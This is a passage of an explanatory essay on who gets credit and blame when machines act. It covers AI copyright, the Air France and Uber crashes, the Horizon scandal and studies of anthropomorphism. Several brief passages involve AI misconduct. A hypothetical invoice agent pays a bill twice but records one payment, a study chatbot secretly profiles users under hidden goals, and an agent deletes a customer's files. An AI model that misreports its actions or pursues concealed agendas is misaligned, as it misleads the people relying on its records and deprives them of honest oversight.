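In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled against Thaler. Judge Millett reasoned from the wording of the Copyright Act. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some of the author's rights pass to a surviving spouse or children, and an owner must sign to transfer a copyright. Machines have no lifespan, family or signature in this sense. She acknowledged that none of these is essential by itself. Many authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century married women wrote copyrighted works although the law barred them from owning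 the copyright. But she thought the provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human.

Thaler pointed out that companies can be authors. Millett replied that the Act says only that an employer is "considered" the author of what its employees create, and that a human being must have created the work. She also relied on CONTU's comparison with the camera and the typewriter as evidence of what people understood when Congress passed the Act in 1976. CONTU had made that comparison while setting artificial intelligence aside as too speculative.

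The court did not rule on whether Thaler could be the author himself, as the person who built and used the machine, because he had not raised that argument with the Copyright Office in time. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal and gave no reason, according to *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026). That leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse it.

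Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the practical effect of the rule will be "thin", because an applicant can name the person who made or used the AI system as the author. This probably understates the effect. The Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose any substantial AI-generated material, and it excluded the AI-generated images from its registration of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, although the application named a human author. But this disclosure requirement depends on applicants telling the truth about how they made the work.

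### Who gets the money for AI art?

Outside the law, people were more willing to credit the machine. In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a blurry portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. Christie's had advertised it as "not the product of a human mind", and Reuters called the sale the first auction of art "created by artificial intelligence". A Paris collective named Obvious had selected, printed and marketed the picture. Obvious received all the money, although it had apparently used, with light changes, code that Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist, had put online.

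In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues tested how such wording affects the credit people give. In their first experiment, about 127 people read a story about an AI system that produced a picture. In one version the picture sold at a prestigious auction house, and in the other it broke copyright law and led to a fine. Participants rated how responsible the system and several people were, and answered four questions about how human-like the system seemed. Participants whose ratings of human-likeness were above the median gave the system an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 from the rest. Human-likeness and responsibility ratings were more strongly correlated when the outcome was bad (0.50) than when it was good (0.21).

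That experiment could not show which view caused the other. In a second experiment, with about 320 people, the researchers described the system to some participants as a tool that an artist used and to others as an AI artist that acted by itself. The second description raised the shares of responsibility given to the system and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and lowered the artist's share. The shifts were modest, roughly 0.3 to 0.4 of a standard deviation. When participants divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the humans only, the technologist's share again rose and the artist's fell, by somewhat larger margins.

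So seeing the machine as an agent moved credit from the person who used the system to the person who built it. The artist still received the most credit in both conditions, ahead of the curator, the technologist and the people whose pictures had trained the system. In the case of Obvious and Barrat, this would mean less credit for Obvious, the collective that promoted its machine as creative, and perhaps more for Barrat, the programmer it left out.

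This is an early finding, and Epstein and colleagues point out some of its limits. The two descriptions differed both in what the machine did and in how human its behaviour sounded, so either difference could have caused the effect. The participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online job site. They took part before image generators were in common use, so their answers may differ from those of people who now use them every week. The researchers did not ask participants how much experience they had with AI.

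### Credit for a theorem

In September 2026 mathematicians quarrelled publicly over credit for work by AI agents. On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents, working for 88 hours, had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", or produce infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival company, had already used the same general strategy to get a blowup in the simpler Euler equations. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour of their progress. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

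Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and asked whether the company's model had learned from them. OpenAI replied that neither its employees nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

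They also disagreed about whose name should go on the paper. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper acknowledging that the company's model had solved the problem, and that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, wanted to leave Alpöge out. Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit, though he has apologised for a remark about Buckmaster's career, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. If Buckmaster's account is right, the paper's only named author would have been someone who had not seen the proof.

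Other mathematicians gave the credit to people on neither side. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes were Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who developed the strategy both teams used. OpenAI has said it will not claim the $1 million prize.

Most descriptions of the work itself made the machine the subject. OpenAI wrote that the "agents arrived at their resolution on Saturday", in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, and Scientific American reported that the company's "internal model has proved" the result. This wording suited OpenAI, which gains from its agents' reputation. A company whose agent had deleted a customer's files might prefer to blame the customer's settings.

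Copyright could not have settled the quarrel, because it does not protect ideas or facts. When courts have had to name an author, they have named a person, such as Sarony or the cricketers' photographer, and in Thaler's case they ruled that the machine could not be the author. But judges can share the everyday habit of crediting machines. Millett wrote near the start of her opinion that "the Creativity Machine made a picture", and ten pages later that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything". She was describing where the picture came from, and then denying that the machine had the intentions the Act expects of an author. Someone who says that an AI system proved a theorem may likewise mean only that the system produced the proof.

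## Who was blamed when autopilots and computers made mistakes?

In 1947 an American military plane flew from Newfoundland to England on autopilot. *Time* magazine wrote that it behaved "as if an invisible crew were working her controls", while the real crew played cards and read books. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) compares reports like this with how American courts, regulators and accident investigators treated automated flight. The autopilot got much of the credit for flying the plane, but the pilot or the airline usually got the blame when something went wrong.

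### Autopilots and cruise control

Lawsuits about autopilots began in the 1950s. The plaintiffs usually sued the airline, even when they suspected the autopilot had caused the accident. In a case that a California appeals court decided in 1968, a faulty autopilot threw an American Airlines plane into a sudden manoeuvre that injured a passenger. The jury found that the airline had been careful enough. The appeals court reversed the verdict and held that the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and could not have been prevented.

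Pilots could also be at fault for leaving the autopilot off. When a small plane crashed in the wake of a large jet, the plaintiff blamed air traffic control, but the court in *Klein v. United States* (1975) blamed the pilot, because the autopilot would have corrected for the turbulence. Manufacturers seldom lost in court. After a passenger plane flew into a mountain, the plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally switched off the autopilot with an unguarded switch. The court ruled in 1962 that the warning in the manual was sufficient protection. A manufacturer could lose if there was physical evidence of a defect, but crashes usually destroy such evidence.

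Federal rules supported this approach. Under one, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Another requires autopilots to be designed so that a pilot who notices a fault has three seconds to correct it while climbing, cruising or descending, and one second while manoeuvring or approaching a runway. Elish and Hwang know of no studies that support these figures.

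Courts also held drivers responsible for speeding when they blamed their cruise control. In 1969 Milton Packin told a New Jersey court that he should not have to pay a speeding ticket because the cruise control had been operating the car. The court ruled that someone who hands a task to an automatic device is still driving. In 1977 Keith Baker argued that his cruise control was defective and that he had not meant to speed, but he lost too.

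Accident investigators also tended to blame the pilot. In 1934 both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed soon after take-off. The official report listed the pilot's failure to try the right fuel tank as the probable cause, although the fuel gauge was faulty and nobody had measured the plane's fuel consumption before it went into service. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, attributed most US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 to the crew. During those years, cockpits were becoming more automated and flying safer.

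This last figure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If machines fail less often, human mistakes will account for a larger share of the remaining accidents, even if investigators are fair. The court cases are also only a selection. A ruling against the pilot usually made the airline liable, so injured passengers could sue someone able to pay damages, unlike the mother in Atlanta whose son was killed by a borrowed car.

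Still, the pattern doesn't fit well with the expectation that people blame whatever they see as acting. Newspapers described early autopilots as though they were pilots, but this did little to shift responsibility away from the human pilots. Elish and Hwang suggest that "pilot error" was the most convenient explanation for everyone except the pilot. They want the law to be able to hold the autopilot's designers responsible, rather than the autopilot itself.

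### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which is built to crumple in a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. An Airbus flight computer normally overrides any command that would make the wings stall, or lose lift. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring systems than steering.

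Over the ocean, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to a mode that does not prevent stalls. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up and kept pulling after the plane began to stall, although recovering from a stall requires pushing the nose down. At one point the other pilot was pushing forward while he pulled back, and neither knew it because neither could feel the other's input through the controls. Eventually the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

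The autopilot had worked by the standards used to certify it, since it detected bad data and returned control to the crew. But years of automated flying had given the junior pilots little practice at flying by hand, and they got control back during an emergency. Certification covers only the software, not how the software and crew work together, so Elish concludes that the pilot was the only part of the system that could officially malfunction.

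The French investigators' report listed the frozen tubes, the way the systems presented information, the crew's training and the crew's actions among the causes. Headlines in American news outlets focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

Headlines had blamed the pilots, but on 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter, overturning their 2023 acquittal. The court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, equal to a few minutes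 of revenue according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Both said they would appeal. The head of the victims' association, whose son died in the crash, said the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated".

The court went further than Elish, who describes control as shared and accepts that the pilots had enough knowledge and time to recover. But the ruling fits her view that moral crumple zones form soon after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has studied the causes. She contrasts this with the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine, which a *New York Times* headline blamed on a "Computer Mistake". The public learned of those accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Patients' reports of pain were also the technicians' only sign that the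 machine had malfunctioned. The Air France pilots had alarms sounding, which made it easy to say that they should have known what to do.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

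The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to NTSB findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. The car's automatic braking had been turned off to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", Fortune (2019) reported, so it was up to Vasquez to brake, but she was looking down towards her phone.

Within days, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The NTSB published its first account of the software failures two months after the crash. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019), who had taken the case because the local prosecutor had worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Shepardson reported for Reuters that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. On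 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its tests in Arizona.

The investigators spread the blame more widely than the prosecutors did. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It lists contributing causes that include Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers, and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less because it has usually been right. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers per car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The unit running the tests had no separate safety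 division or formal safety plan. Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have recognised Herzberg and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact.

One objection to calling Vasquez a moral crumple zone is that she really was negligent, because she had been hired to watch the road and wasn't watching it. A similar objection applies to Elish's other main example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and was letting cooling water escape, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically.

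Elish doesn't deny any of this. She writes that the operators at Three Mile Island "without a doubt" contributed to the accident and made it worse, but she argues that their mistakes had causes too. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The managers knew about the clogged filter that started the trouble and had chosen to keep the reactor running. Elish also questions whether it was reasonable to give anyone the safety driver's job in Tempe, since decades of research had found that people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them and then taking over at a moment's notice. Google had changed the direction of its self-driving programme because it did not think it could solve this problem. In comments reported by MIT Technology Review, Elish argues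 that regulators should ask whether the role is reasonable.

This is a good argument for blaming Uber more, but a weaker one for blaming Vasquez less. Boredom makes attention wander, but it doesn't make people look at a phone. Blaming Uber more also doesn't require blaming Vasquez less, since a prosecutor could in principle charge both a distracted driver and the company that left her alone with a dull and dangerous job. The best evidence for a moral crumple zone in Tempe is therefore that only Vasquez faced a criminal charge.

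### "Computer error"

Pilots and safety drivers sit next to the machine when it fails. But when a company's computer sends a wrong bill, the customer often never meets the person who runs the computer, and the company can try to blame the computer.

American courts rejected this excuse. In *Ford Motor Credit Co. v. Swarens* (1969), a finance company had repossessed a car from a man who was up to date with his payments and had shown its collectors his cancelled cheques. The company blamed a computer error. The Kentucky court answered that people feed data into computers and interpret the results, and that trusting a computer to be infallible was hardly a defence when the company had had so many chances to correct the error.

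A federal appeals court took the same view in *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972). A driver let his car insurance lapse, had an accident, and then paid the overdue premium. State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. The court wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and held State Farm to the policy because the computer had only followed the information and directions that people gave it.

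Banks more often argued that the computer was right and the customer was wrong. *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts* (Wein, 1992), an article in a Harvard law journal, collects several of these disputes. In 1980 Dorothy Judd sued Citibank for $800 after its records showed cash machine withdrawals by her on two afternoons. Her employer confirmed in a letter that she had been at work, and the judge accepted her account over the bank's computer records.

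A customer named Stagg fared much worse. He deposited $608 at a cash machine on 4 January and did not notice that the slip was dated 4 March. When he received an overdraft notice in April, he told the bank about the mistake and demanded his money. A week later the bank filed a complaint of felony theft against him, and he spent two days in jail. The misdated slip turned up in May, and Stagg eventually settled for $50,000, of which the bank's president paid $19,000 and its vice-president $1,000.

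Both of these customers eventually won, but they had unusually good evidence. Wein says that a customer's memory is usually not enough to overcome a bank's records. The banks' argument was also harder to counter than State Farm's. A company that says "the computer did it" has admitted that something went wrong, so a court only has to decide who is responsible. If the company says that its records are correct, the customer must first prove that there was an error.

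Wein also noticed that the law held people responsible for machines more firmly than for other people. A business that hires an independent contractor can often escape liability for the contractor's mistakes, but a business that gives the same work to a computer usually can't. Wein thought the law might one day treat some intelligent machines as independent contractors, even where that would protect their owners. The furniture maker would then not be legally responsible for the AI agent's second payment, although the agent has no money of its own to repay it.

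The excuse had a better chance of working outside court. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum lists blaming the computer as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are the large number of people who work on any system, the belief that bugs are inevitable, and the practice of owning software while disclaiming liability for it. Her examples of people who blame the computer include bank clerks, ticket agents and students with late papers. Once people have this explanation, they tend to stop looking for others, and nobody has to answer for the harm.

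Even some people who understood computers well blamed them for errors. For *It's the Computer's Fault* (1995), the computer scientist Batya Friedman interviewed 29 male undergraduates majoring in computer science about imaginary cases in which a computer gave a cancer patient too much radiation or rejected a qualified job applicant. Of the students, 83% said computers make decisions, have intentions, or both, but only 21% consistently held the computer morally responsible for the error.

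Most of the students saw some agency in the computer despite their training, but far fewer blamed it. Friedman had no comparison group of people who knew little about computers, so her interviews cannot show whether experience had weakened the tendency to see agency in machines. Six students out of 29 is also a small basis for estimating how many people blame computers.

### The Post Office and Horizon

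In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, most of them self-employed and running a branch alongside a shop, used it to record sales and count cash. If Horizon showed more money than there was in the till, the Post Office expected them to make up the difference, and many paid from their savings. Many who rang the helpline were told that nobody else was having trouble.

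Some of these shortfalls did not exist. In 2015, for example, someone at a branch serving the Scottish village of Dalmellington tried to record an £8,000 cash delivery. The screen seemed to freeze, so they kept pressing "enter". Horizon recorded the delivery four times, which made the branch appear £24,000 short. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

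British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions itself. In 2010, Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was wrongly convicted of stealing more than £74,000 and sent to prison while pregnant.

The law made it easier to rely on Horizon's figures. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records in a criminal trial. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this requirement, and Parliament did so with effect from 2000. Courts then applied to computers an older presumption, used for things like speedometers and traffic lights, that a mechanical instrument was working unless there was evidence that it was not.

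The Law Commission had accepted the view that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from mistakes in the data that people enter. Horizon's errors did not fit this description. A subpostmaster could see a shortfall immediately, but one caused by a bug looked the same as one caused by theft or bad arithmetic. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that could tell them apart.

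The presumption was only part of the reason these people were convicted. Misra's lawyers challenged Horizon at her trial with the help of an expert, and the jury still found her guilty. Other defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding prison. The Post Office also failed to disclose what it knew. In July 2013 a barrister advised it that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had known about bugs and had not mentioned them in his evidence. Even a stricter rule would have depended on the Post Office disclosing such information honestly.

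The courts eventually accepted that the machine had been at fault. In 2019, in a case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had repeatedly caused false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's defence of the system to "maintaining that the earth is flat". In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and said that the Post Office had in effect tried to make defendants prove their innocence. In 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of overturning most of the remaining convictions by statute.

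The presumption has been slower to change. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence in January 2025 on how criminal courts should treat evidence produced by software. A group of lawyers and computer scientists had already proposed in 2021 that anyone relying on such evidence should first disclose the system's known bugs and the records of how its operators had dealt with them. This would give defendants information they could use to challenge the presumption, but it would also add work in cases where nobody seriously doubts the computer.

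State Farm had wanted the court to blame its computer, whereas the Post Office wanted nobody to suspect that Horizon was at fault. Once people ruled out Horizon as the cause of a loss, the subpostmaster was usually the only one left to blame. An AI agent could put the furniture maker's bookkeeper in the same position if it paid a bill twice but entered only one payment in the ledger. Anyone who trusted the ledger would see £4,000 missing and ask what the bookkeeper had done with it.

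The Horizon case doesn't clearly show that people stopped questioning computers because they had become used to them. The presumption does treat a complicated new accounting system like a speedometer, but the Post Office also had money and a reputation to protect, and would have had reasons to defend Horizon however unfamiliar it was. The people who used Horizon every day were often the first to suspect it. Many of the judges and jurors who trusted it had probably never used it, although by then they would have used plenty of other computers.

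## Do people see less agency in a machine as they get used to it?

The disputes over trains, cars, cameras and office computers don't show clearly whether people see less agency in a machine as they get used to it. English juries kept naming carts and coaches as causes of death long after they became ordinary, while a judge in Atlanta saw no agency in cars when they were still new. The copyright commission's view of computers in 1978 could have come from experience with them or from how limited they were. Nobody in these cases asked the same people about a machine before and after they got used to it. Psychologists have tried to do this, and the two theories they usually start from make opposite predictions.

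### Two predictions

*On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) explains anthropomorphism with three factors. As Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) summarise them in *How AI Companionship Develops*, people are more likely to see human qualities in a thing when they know of human qualities that might apply to it, when they need to deal with it effectively, and when they lack strong ties to other people. The theory holds that people draw on what they know about being a person when they want to predict something they know little about. Once they learn how the thing works, they can use that knowledge to predict it better. In the first month, the furniture maker's bookkeeper might say that the agent thought the reminder was a new bill. After a year, the bookkeeper might say only that it identifies bills by reference number.

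On this theory, knowledge reduces anthropomorphism, but time alone does not necessarily do so, because a person can use a machine for years without learning to predict it. AI agents differ from simpler machines in that the best way to predict them is often to ask what they are trying to do, as Dennett argued of chess computers. The bookkeeper may learn this from a year with the invoice agent, and experience would then support describing the machine as an agent.

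Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass predicted the opposite in the 1990s. They argued that the human brain evolved in a world where only living things, and mostly people, behaved socially, so it responds to praise from a computer much as it would to praise from a person. Heyselaar quotes their claim that all people "automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media", whatever their age or knowledge. On this theory, which became known as Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), neither practice nor the passing of time should make much difference, because brains do not evolve in thirty years.

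Early experiments seemed to support them, and Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) list several in *Building a Stronger CASA*. People rated a computer more favourably when researchers told them it was their teammate, and they preferred computers that flattered them. They thought a computer with a female voice knew more about love and relationships, and one with a male voice knew more about computers.

The two theories conflict less than they appear to. Epley and his co-authors mainly explain what people think a machine is like, while Reeves and Nass describe reactions that require no belief. A bookkeeper who is certain that the agent has no mind might still type "thank you" to it. So if people stop being polite to a machine, that doesn't show they have stopped thinking of it as something that acts, and they could also change their beliefs but remain polite.

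### Politeness to a desktop computer

The most direct test of whether these reactions fade is Heyselaar's repeat of the politeness experiment. In 1994, students rated a computer tutor more kindly when they answered on the tutor's own machine than on another, but Heyselaar's participants in 2022 rated it the same on both. Polite answers also tend to be more alike than honest ones. In 1994 the ratings varied less on the tutor's machine (2.0) than on the other (2.5), but in the repeat they varied about as much on both (2.2 and 2.1).

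Inexperience can't easily explain the 1994 result, because the participants used computers every day and many wrote their own programs. Heyselaar's explanation is that they were used to word processing and e-mail, but not to a computer that taught them something and then praised its own teaching. On this view, the familiarity that matters is familiarity with machines that behave socially, and even computer experts can lack it.

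Other experiments seem to fit the theory. By Heyselaar's account, researchers found social reactions to a talking navigation system in 2005, a lost robot asking for help in 2016 and the voice assistant Alexa, all fairly new at the time. They found none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021, which Heyselaar counts as no longer novel. But robots had probably not lost their novelty by then. *One size fits all?* (Nientimp, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a small home robot that recruited 32 people in 2021, none of whom had interacted with a social robot before. If researchers decide whether a technology was novel after they know the result, the theory can explain almost any result. To avoid this, they would need to ask participants how much experience they have with the technology.

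Heyselaar gives several reasons for caution besides the possibility that participants thought the two computers shared data. The original model of computer was no longer available. Nass and his colleagues also studied reactions other than politeness, and nobody had directly repeated those studies. Even if the effect did disappear, it could have done so at any time in those thirty years.

There is also a statistical reason. The 1994 difference of 1.1 points came from only 20 people, and such a large difference in a small sample may exaggerate the true effect. Heyselaar chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but it could have missed a small one. The participants also came from different countries. The first study used Stanford students and the later one recruited through a Dutch university, although the tutor still taught facts about American life. People have probably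 become less polite to desktop computers, but how much less is uncertain.

Gambino and colleagues suggest a different reading of results like this. When Nass began his work, people had no habits for talking to machines, so they used the ones they had for talking to each other. They have had a lot of practice since then, as the share of American households with a computer rose from under 40% in 1997 to over 80% in 2016. People may now have separate habits for machines and follow them just as automatically. Someone who says "timer, ten minutes" to a kitchen speaker may be acting without thought, having learned that speakers don't need a "please". This would explain why politeness disappeared, but it leaves open whether people see any less agency in the machine.

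### A changing public picture of AI

Evidence about AI mostly points the other way. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". They surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 12 months, with samples that matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and education, and collected 11,790 usable metaphors. The share that treated AI as human-like, measured with the pronoun-based score for anthropomorphism, rose by 34% in relative terms, though human-like metaphors were still a minority at the end.

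Metaphors of AI as a teacher, friend or assistant became more common, while computer and search engine metaphors became rarer. The metaphors became 41% warmer, as measured by how close their wording was to words such as "kind" or "friendly". A similar measure of competence fell by 8%. This fall may mean that people were noticing AI's mistakes, but it may also reflect the decline of metaphors such as the search engine, which were among those that scored highest for competence.

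A more human-like metaphor doesn't always imply more agency. Comparisons with children, such as "AI is like a child that needs to learn", became more common, but people don't expect a child to plan well or answer for what it does. The survey shows that Americans increasingly described AI as they would a person. It provides weaker evidence that they came to see AI as more able to act on its own, and no evidence about whether they would blame it.

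Cheng and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions, because they surveyed different people each month. Over those 16 months, more Americans tried AI and companies released new models, including Google's Gemini. A person who used a clumsy chatbot in 2023 and a fluent one in 2024 could have switched from "search engine" to "assistant" because "assistant" described the newer chatbot more accurately.

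Companies also changed how they talked about their products. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment that tested different messages about language models and found that presenting them as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to them. Some of the rise in human-like metaphors could therefore come from advertising and news coverage, and would have happened even among people who never used AI.

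Surveys that compare heavy and light users at one point in time avoid some of these problems. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 Americans and found that 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, with higher ratings among those who used it more. Andreea Zaman and Scott Hale, writing in *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), point out that a one-time survey like this one cannot show when or why the belief arises.

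Heavy use may make people see a mind in ChatGPT, or people who see a mind in it may enjoy it more and use it more. Heavy users are also more likely to pay for better versions, so they may be rating a different machine. And consciousness is closer to the capacity to feel than to the capacity to plan and act. Someone could think an invoice agent makes its own decisions without thinking it feels anything.

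### Following the same people

A better way to study the effect of experience is to question the same people repeatedly. The 32 people in the home robot study spent at least 20 minutes a day for three days with a Cozmo, a toy-sized robot that shows emotions, recognises faces and plays games. Nientimp and colleagues had them rate how human-like it was before they started and again on the third day, and the ratings went up.

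Three days with Cozmo did not change how participants behaved towards the robot. In one task they chose between items such as two blue pens and one black pen, knowing that Cozmo would choose next. A considerate person would take a blue pen to leave the robot a choice of colours, but participants were no more likely to do this after the three days. This may be because, as the researchers suspected, few people think a robot wants a pen. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the rise in the ratings could have come from answering the same questions twice.

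Three days is too short for a routine to form. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, ran a longer trial with a proper comparison group. They randomly assigned people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of the 183 who started, 155 finished. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated how human-like the chatbot or the games were.

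This design could have shown whether people's views of the chatbot changed with use, but Guingrich and Graziano mainly studied how it affected users' social lives. They tested whether loneliness and several other measures changed over time, but report no such test for anthropomorphism. Their anthropomorphism scale also combined agency with feelings, consciousness and general human-likeness. They took the first rating after a week of use, when any rise like the one with Cozmo might already have happened.

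People who said on the first day that they wanted company or someone to talk to tended to see the chatbot as more human-like over the following three weeks (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness made no difference (0.03). This partly supports the social factor in Epley's theory, but it also gives a reason to doubt surveys of heavy users. A wish for company could lead people both to use chatbots more and to see them as more human-like, without either one causing the other.

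The trial also suggests that people can lose interest in a machine for reasons that have little to do with its mind. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial ended, 40 of 65 word-game players said they had kept playing, but only 14 of 65 chatbot users said they had kept chatting.

Hwang and her colleagues tracked perceived agency more closely. They recruited people who already used Replika or a similar service, Character.ai, and asked them to chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot called Study Bot. The researchers had told it little more than to listen, respond and keep its answers short. Participants rated it on a seven-point scale after each session, and the researchers compared these ratings with the ones participants had earlier given their own companions. The study had 110 participants in the first week and 84 in the fourth.

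Hwang and colleagues found that participants at first saw nearly as much agency, or ability to think and plan, in Study Bot, a plain chatbot, as in the companions they already had. The gap was 0.15 points at first, widened to 0.55 in the second week, and then narrowed to 0.33 and later 0.27. Participants saw much more capacity to feel in their own companions than in Study Bot, and that gap stayed between 0.77 and 0.90 points.

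The high first rating probably reflects what people expected from their own companions, since they had barely met Study Bot. If so, a bookkeeper's first view of an invoice agent may depend heavily on the chatbot they use at home. The later recovery is harder to interpret because the people who dropped out may have been the least impressed, which would raise the average. The researchers predict that the two sets of ratings would match after a few more sessions, but they base this on a curve fitted to only four sessions. Everyone in the study already liked a chatbot enough to have used it for over a month, so the results may not apply to someone whose employer has just installed one.

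Guingrich and Graziano summarise two other studies, which had opposite results. In the 2021 study, 118 people had seven short chats over three weeks with Mitsuku, an older chatbot, and came to like it less and tell it less about themselves. In the 2025 study, people who used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot in a personal way for five weeks became more attached to it. The newer chatbots may have been more enjoyable to talk to. Liking and attachment are different from seeing agency, but the contrast suggests that the effect of familiarity depends on which machine people get used to.

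### Showing people how it works

If knowledge reduces anthropomorphism, people should see a chatbot as less human once someone shows them how it works. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, came close to testing this. For about a month, 22 adults chatted with a friendly chatbot named Day. They did not know that a second language model planned each session by writing a psychological profile of the user, a selection of memories and a list of goals for the conversation. Day also followed one of two strategies, either probing the same subject further or getting "bored" and changing it.

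Before they knew any of this, half of the participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have an agenda of its own. In a final interview, the researchers showed each of them the profile, memories and goals. All 22 reinterpreted their conversations. Some realised that they had mistaken a fixed strategy for learning. One had thought that Day had noticed a reluctance to discuss deeper matters, but that version of Day never went deeper with anyone. Another participant was unimpressed and said that nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to use one.

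Yet Yun and colleagues report that people still talked about Day as an agent after the reveal, saying that it "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". Most still thought that it had adapted to them. Similarly, Friedman had earlier found that most computer science students said computers make decisions or have intentions, despite knowing how to program them.

What the participants learned was itself a description of goals, so the study doesn't show that knowledge makes no difference. Someone who discovers that a chatbot had a written list of things to find out about them has good reason to say that it wanted to know. One participant concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". A better test of Epley's theory would describe the mechanism without mentioning goals, for instance by showing how a language model generates each word. The study was also small, and its participants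 were mostly in their twenties and recruited through acquaintances. It shows that people can keep using agentive language after an explanation, but it can't show how much their beliefs changed, because the researchers interviewed them only at the end.

### "Whatever hasn't been done yet"

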